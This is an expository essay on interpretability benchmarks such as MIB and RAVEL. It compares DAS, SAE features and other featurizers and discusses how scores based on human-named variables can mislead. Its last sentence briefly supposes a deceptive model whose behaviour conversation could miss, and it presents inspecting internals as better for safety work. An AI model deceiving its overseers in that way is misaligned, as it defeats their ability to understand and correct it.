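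The same literature has less direct evidence for addition itself. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* credits Quirke and Barez with identifying carry subcircuits in the addition of many-digit numbers. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) divides five-digit addition by a transformer into steps such as "Use Carry", which adds the carry from the previous column, and "Use Carry and Further Carry", which also passes a carry to the next column. The paper takes these steps from how people add and asserts that the network uses them, so the labels alone are weak evidence that the network learned a carry.

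How useful a carry variable is to a model may depend on how the model writes its answer. Llama 3.1 8B answers MIB's questions with a single token, so it never has to produce the tens digit separately. Gemma 2 2B seems a better candidate because it writes one digit at a time and has to determine the tens digit before it writes the units. It could still do this by estimating the whole sum, without computing a separate carry. MIB found even less evidence of a carry variable in Gemma than in Llama, but it searched at only two token positions, and Gemma gets about a third of these sums wrong.

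## What benchmarks scored on human-named attributes can show

Facts about cities seem a safer target for a benchmark than the carry, which Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B may not have. A language model can output the country a city is in, so something inside it must distinguish French cities from Japanese ones. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from such facts, and Mueller and colleagues later included part of it in MIB.

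### Changing a city's country and nothing else

RAVEL lists a country, language, continent, timezone, latitude and longitude for each of 3,552 cities. It also covers Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. To test whether certain directions in the residual stream hold a city's country, a researcher gives the model a question about Paris and overwrites those directions with their values from a prompt about Tokyo. The model should now place Paris in Japan, but it should still say that Paris is in Europe and that people there speak French. The score combines these requirements:

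Cause = share of questions about the chosen attribute that get the second city's answer

Iso = share of questions about the other attributes that keep the first city's answer

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

If only Cause counted, a researcher could get a perfect score by replacing the whole activation, which changes every attribute of Paris to Tokyo's. Under the combined score, that patch gets about 50% at best. A patch that does nothing also gets 50%, because it passes every Iso test and fails every Cause test.

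MIB keeps three of the city attributes, and half of the questions still concern the attribute being changed. The table gives the mean IIA over the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent, with the best layer in brackets. The orthogonal featurizer is the simpler of the two extensions of DAS in the 2025 competition that Arad and colleagues describe.

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
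| Orthogonal featurizer | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) |
| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Masked neurons | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| Masked SAE features | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Masked principal components | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
| Full vector | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |

Doing nothing would again score about 50%. For the country, DAS at its best layer scores 14 points above that, and SAE features score 7 points above.

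Country is the hardest attribute for almost every method, perhaps partly because of how Llama computes the continent. MIB's causal model treats country, continent and language as separate variables, but a country determines the continent of nearly all its cities. If Llama works out the continent from the country, a patch that successfully changes Paris's country to one in Asia will also change its continent. The benchmark will count that as a failure, so we don't know what score a perfect method would get.

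### Why the ranking may mislead

Mueller and colleagues report that DAS is consistently the best method and that SAE features do no better than ordinary neurons. It is tempting to conclude that SAEs produce poor features. One could object as follows:

1. A method scores well only if it finds a variable on the benchmark's list.
2. A model may compute with variables that are not on the list, so a method that recovered them exactly could score badly.
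3. DAS trains on the list and an SAE does not, so the gap between them reflects access to the answer as well as the quality of the features.

IIA scores depend on the list because a person has to write the causal model behind them. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, add that IIA uses only the causal model's outputs. If two causal models with different variables predict the same output for every tested swap, a method gets the same score under both. So even a perfect score doesn't show that the list has the right variables.

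### How correct features can score badly

A method could recover a model's variables exactly and still get a low score. Suppose a network stores each city's position as two diagonal coordinates, s = latitude + longitude and d = latitude − longitude, along perpendicular directions. Separate groups of neurons read s and d, and the last layer computes latitude as (s + d)/2 and longitude as (s − d)/2. One city is at latitude 10 and longitude 30, and another is at latitude 50 and longitude 10.

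| Patch into the first city | s | d | Latitude | Longitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | −20 | 10 | 30 |
| Only s from the second city | 60 | −20 | 20 | 40 |
| Only d from the second city | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Both | 60 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Result that the latitude test requires | 80 | 20 | 50 | 30 |

A method that found s and d exactly could score at most 50%, because no choice between them changes the latitude alone. DAS trains on the required answers, so it would find the direction that mixes s and d equally and score 100%. That result would be correct, because the direction does control the latitude, but it would not show that the neurons work with diagonals.

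Huang and colleagues did find latitude and longitude hard to separate in Llama 2 7B, but this model can't be as simple as the invented one, or DAS would have separated them easily. Country and language were also hard to separate, while language and continent were not. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the cause is in the model, and Huang and colleagues treat such failures as evidence of how the model organises its knowledge. A benchmark can therefore reveal something about a model when every method fails on the same pairs, much as the failure of linear probes for black and white discs in Othello-GPT was a sign that the labels were wrong.

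An experiment by Muratore and Mathis gives direct evidence that a method can follow a model's own state more closely and still score lower. They trained two subspaces in Gemma 2 2B to hold the position of the chosen option in multiple-choice science questions, one using the correct answers and the other using the probabilities Gemma gave to the four options. They then swapped the values in each subspace between questions. When Gemma had answered the source question wrongly, the patched model gave the same wrong choice in 85.9% of cases with the subspace trained on Gemma's probabilities, and in 72.1% with the one trained on correct answers. Yet on MIB's score, which leaves out questions the model gets wrong, the subspace trained on correct answers scored slightly higher, at 71.5% against 70.0%.

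This experiment covers one layer of one model, and the difference in MIB's score is small. The result shows that a score based on correct answers can be higher for the less faithful of two methods. Both subspaces represent the same human-named variable, so the result doesn't show that Gemma uses a variable missing from the list.

### What access to the list is worth

DAS has large advantages on the city attributes, because MIB supplies 100,000 training examples for them and DAS trains directly on the benchmark's measure of success. Huang and colleagues' results for Llama 2 7B, averaged over all entity types, suggest how much such advantages matter.

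| Method | Supervision used to build the features | Score on new entities | Score on new wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | None | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial probe | The attribute's values | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| DAS | Answers that should change | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | Answers that should change and answers that should not | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Most of these methods differ in more than supervision, but DAS and multi-task DAS look for the same kind of subspace. Multi-task DAS also trains on answers that should stay the same, which raised its score by 3.6 points on new entities and 8.3 on new wordings. The SAE scored slightly lower than a patch that does nothing would, possibly because an SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly, which can damage information the patch was meant to leave alone.

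The correct answers may be the least important part of this help. Muratore and Mathis replaced them with the model's own probabilities and paired the prompts at random. In one layer of Gemma, the resulting subspace for the position of the right option in simple multiple-choice questions scored 90.8%, compared with 91.4% with full supervision. On RAVEL, however, their method scored below DAS. They also still had to specify the possible answers and how a swap should change them, which meant choosing the variable in advance. An SAE builds its dictionary without that part of the help.

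SAEs also get some supervision in MIB. After an SAE has built its dictionary, MIB trains a mask on the benchmark's own score to select the most useful entries. The masks for neurons are trained the same way, so access to the list can't explain why neurons score a little higher than SAE features on all three attributes. A mismatch between the list and the model's variables still could. In the network with diagonal coordinates, many neurons might each hold a different mixture of s and d, and a mask could select the mixtures closest to latitude. If an SAE had correctly separated s from d, the mask could not select among such mixtures.

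*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) offers a better test of whether DAS's lead depends on its access. Its method divides activation space into many overlapping regions, each with a centre and a few directions along which nearby activations vary. It builds the regions without attribute labels, and a supervised mask then selects among them, as with SAEs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method scored 62.8% on country, compared with 64.1% for DAS and 57.6% for SAE features. It scored 67.3% on language, compared with 69.1% for DAS, and 81.6% on continent, compared with 81.1% for DAS.

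Most of the gap between DAS and SAEs on these attributes therefore disappears with a different unsupervised method, which suggests SAEs are a poor way to isolate them. The comparison somewhat favors the regions, because Shafran and colleagues trained them on MIB's own prompts, while the SAEs were trained on general text. But the principal components were also computed from MIB's prompts, and the regions beat them by 8 to 10 points. The regions don't close the gap for every variable. In multiple-choice questions, they scored 70.5% in Llama, far below the 91.7% for DAS.

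### When a human attribute is what matters

Training on a human-named attribute is not an unfair advantage when the goal is to control that attribute. For example, one of RAVEL's attributes is the gender bias of an occupation. Someone who wants to stop a model from using gender when it recommends job applicants needs to control gender, whatever variables the model would otherwise use. DAS is designed to provide that control, and RAVEL measures whether the change leaves the person's other attributes unchanged.

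Mueller and colleagues also interpret their ranking more cautiously than the objection suggests. They write that it is not surprising that DAS does best, since it is supervised, and call its score a "skyline" for judging unsupervised methods. In a footnote, they warn that a model's concepts may not relate to those that people use for the same task. In their conclusion, they question SAEs only as a way to find "known causal variables". In the abstract, however, they omit this restriction and write that SAE features are no better than neurons.

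The attributes humans list are also often good ones. For the position of the right option in simple multiple-choice questions, DAS reached 91% in Llama, while swapping the whole vector got only 68% and Muratore and Mathis found that a random subspace got 33%. DAS's 100% for the answer itself is less impressive, because swapping the whole vector also reaches 100%. Near the end of the model, copying the whole vector copies the answer too.

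So MIB gives good evidence that DAS is better for controlling a chosen attribute, but much weaker evidence that it is better at revealing which variables a model uses in its computation, because no part of the score depends on discovering a variable.

### When a high score means little

The orthogonal featurizer raised the best score for a city's country from 64% to 79%, and a more flexible featurizer reached 78%. The orthogonal featurizer may have found part of the model's representation of the country that DAS had missed, or it may have learned to produce the required answers through a mechanism the model doesn't use.

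*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* gives a theoretical reason to take the second possibility seriously. It proves that, under certain assumptions, for any algorithm and any network that solves the task, some mapping aligns the two perfectly. The two most important assumptions are that no two inputs produce the same activation at a layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activation that produces it. The others are that the inputs are countable and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

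The proof uses the fact that if every input produces a different activation, the activation identifies the input. A flexible enough mapping can therefore assign to each activation whatever value the algorithm would compute for that input, even if the network never computes it. After a swap, the mapping can turn the new values back into an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. Every swap then succeeds, and the IIA is 100%.

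The theorem shows only that such a mapping exists, so the researchers also tried to learn one. They used prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". Their algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. With a flexible enough mapping, they reached an IIA of 100% in Pythia models with random weights, which could not do the task. The same method reached an IIA of more than 80% on a small, untrained network designed to compare pairs of vectors.

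More flexible mappings also changed the apparent location of a variable. When the researchers used only rotations, as DAS does, the trained small network's variables for "these two vectors are equal" seemed to fade by the third layer. With flexible mappings, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related formal point that exact agreement under interventions does not show where each of the algorithm's variables is in the network.

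One safeguard is to allow only linear mappings. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do encode some variables this way. But researchers who follow this rule would miss any variable with a non-linear encoding, and parasite features such as the apparent carry in Llama show that even linear mappings are not completely safe. Sutter and colleagues still recommend more expressive mappings where simple ones fail, if researchers check that the apparent causal pathway is real.

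Researchers could check the 79% on countries in several ways. They could train the same featurizer on a copy of Llama with random weights, though that copy would have learned nothing about countries. A more demanding check would assign each city a random country and train the featurizer to make swaps follow those assignments. If it succeeded, its success with the real countries would be weak evidence. Researchers could also test cities left out of training, since the mapping for "Juana" and "Kristi" failed on names that had not appeared in training. Arad and colleagues also call for more controls.

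### Scoring against rival causal models

A benchmark could test each patch against several causal models instead of one. In an alternative to MIB's causal model for cities, the network looks up the country and derives the continent from it. If researchers patch the country from Tokyo into Paris, MIB's model predicts "Europe" and the alternative predicts "Asia". Researchers could score existing patches against both predictions. But replacing the whole activation would also produce "Asia". To detect this, the benchmark would also need to test attributes that the country does not determine, such as the exact latitude.

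Comparing rival algorithms is informative only if the mapping between the network and each algorithm is restricted. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* compared three algorithms for the small network. One stored whether each of two pairs was equal, one stored this only for the left pair, and one copied the first vector. With flexible mappings, the two algorithms based on equality both scored nearly 100% in every layer, so their scores did not favor either one. The algorithm that copied the first vector stayed near 50%. The researchers attribute this to the limited capacity of their mapping, since the network seems to hold the vector.

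The larger problem is that a person has to think of the rival causal models. A longer list is more likely to include a correct one, but every variable in it still comes from a person.

### Networks with known mechanisms

Another part of MIB compares ways of finding the components that matter for a task. Most of its tests measure how closely the selected components reproduce the whole model's behaviour, and by that measure exact patching of each connection was among the best methods in GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues also trained a network to contain a known circuit, which let them check directly whether a method found the right connections. In that network, exact patching identified the true connections less well than random scores did, at 0.28 against 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They suspect they ran it on too few examples, but the contrast shows that a method can do well on behaviour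 in one network and fail to find the mechanism in another.

MIB has no such test for causal variables. The small networks that add by rotation would be good candidates, because experiments have identified the frequencies their output depends on, and few people would have thought to list those frequencies. However, results from small networks may not carry over to language models. If people design the mechanism instead, they will tend to build in variables they already understand, and Mueller and colleagues note that hand-crafted circuits limit such benchmarks to fairly simple tasks. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) takes a related approach by testing the metrics on simulated systems.

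### Predicting new interventions

A benchmark could instead score researchers' predictions of what a network will do after interventions that weren't used to find the variable. The variable wouldn't need a human name, so a position on a circle of period 5 could score as well as a digit. RAVEL already tests new entities and new wordings, but it always uses the same kind of intervention.

Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces to hold the position of the right option in questions with letters as labels, then tested them on questions with digits as labels. When the source question had digits, the swap still changed the answer as predicted in 92% to 96% of pairs. When the question receiving the patch had digits, it worked in only 45% to 49%, although the model answered 95% of such questions correctly without a patch. The subspace therefore holds the position in a form that doesn't depend on the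 source's labels, but the model must also use something else when it answers with a digit. Subspaces found by DAS and by the researchers' own method behaved alike, and the standard score would not have revealed the problem in either.

The benchmark couldn't score explanations on prediction alone, because a copy of the network would predict the effect of every intervention perfectly without explaining anything. It would also have to limit the length or complexity of an explanation, and there is no agreed way to set the limit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* points out that research on probes faced the same trade-off between complexity and accuracy and never resolved it.

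### Letting the model's geometry suggest the variables

Methods such as Shafran and colleagues' can propose candidate variables without a list of named attributes. For 61% of the 670 regions they examined, at least one of the three nearest regions had the same theme, so a broad concept such as emotion seems to cover several neighbouring regions. The centres of the regions were enough to control a city's attributes in Gemma, but when the variable was the position of the right option, removing the directions within each region cut the score from 80% to 39%. The shape of an encoding therefore differs between variables, and a method limited to single directions could miss this.

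But the evaluation still depends on human concepts. In MIB, a supervised mask selects the parts that match a named attribute. The researchers also measured what share of each reconstruction came from interpretable parts: 96% for their regions and 29% for SAEs. An SAE feature counted as interpretable only if its written description related to the text. A feature that tracked a real variable with no ordinary name would probably count as a failure. To avoid this, researchers would need to test the effects of each proposed part before deciding whether they can describe it.

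### New words for a model's concepts

If a useful variable has no name, people could invent one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that interpretability needs new words for mach​ines' concepts and for human concepts that people want to teach machines. They assume that people and models divide up the world differently. Their best example comes from chess, where earlier researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero that were new to human players and taught them to four top grandmasters.

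A new word could also keep researchers from reading too much into a familiar one. In 2017, OpenAI found a unit in a language model whose activity followed the sentiment of a text and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues suggest a label such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that the model's concept probably differs from the human one. The same caution would apply to a subspace that passes most of the tests for "country", because it may match the human concept on the benchmark's questions but differ from it elsewhere.

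Hewitt and colleagues discuss several objections, including that the differences will disappear as models improve. They reply that superhuman systems are likely to widen the gap, since people don't yet know how to do what those systems do. Another objection is that existing language can already describe anything. They accept that this may be true, but think long descriptions are hard to combine with other ideas, just as it would be hard to discuss houses if we had to define the word each time. This is more an argument that new words are convenient than that they are necessary. For the variables in arithmetic, a short formula often works as well as a new word.

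As a demonstration, they added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the vectors for those words. One word let them control the length of responses, and another made responses more varied. A third was meant to capture the model's own idea of a good response. The words for length and variety show that a model can learn a human concept from a new word, but they are not evidence that the method can uncover an unfamiliar variable inside a model.

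New words are also hard to turn into a benchmark. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that models teach people such concepts in conversation. They acknowledge that the result then depends on each person's background and replies, which makes experiments hard to control or repeat. Other models could partly replace the human learners, but only tests with people can show whether people have understood. Conversation may also miss important behaviour, particularly if the model is deceptive, so Kim and colleagues think inspecting a model's internals directly is better suited to high-stakes safety work.
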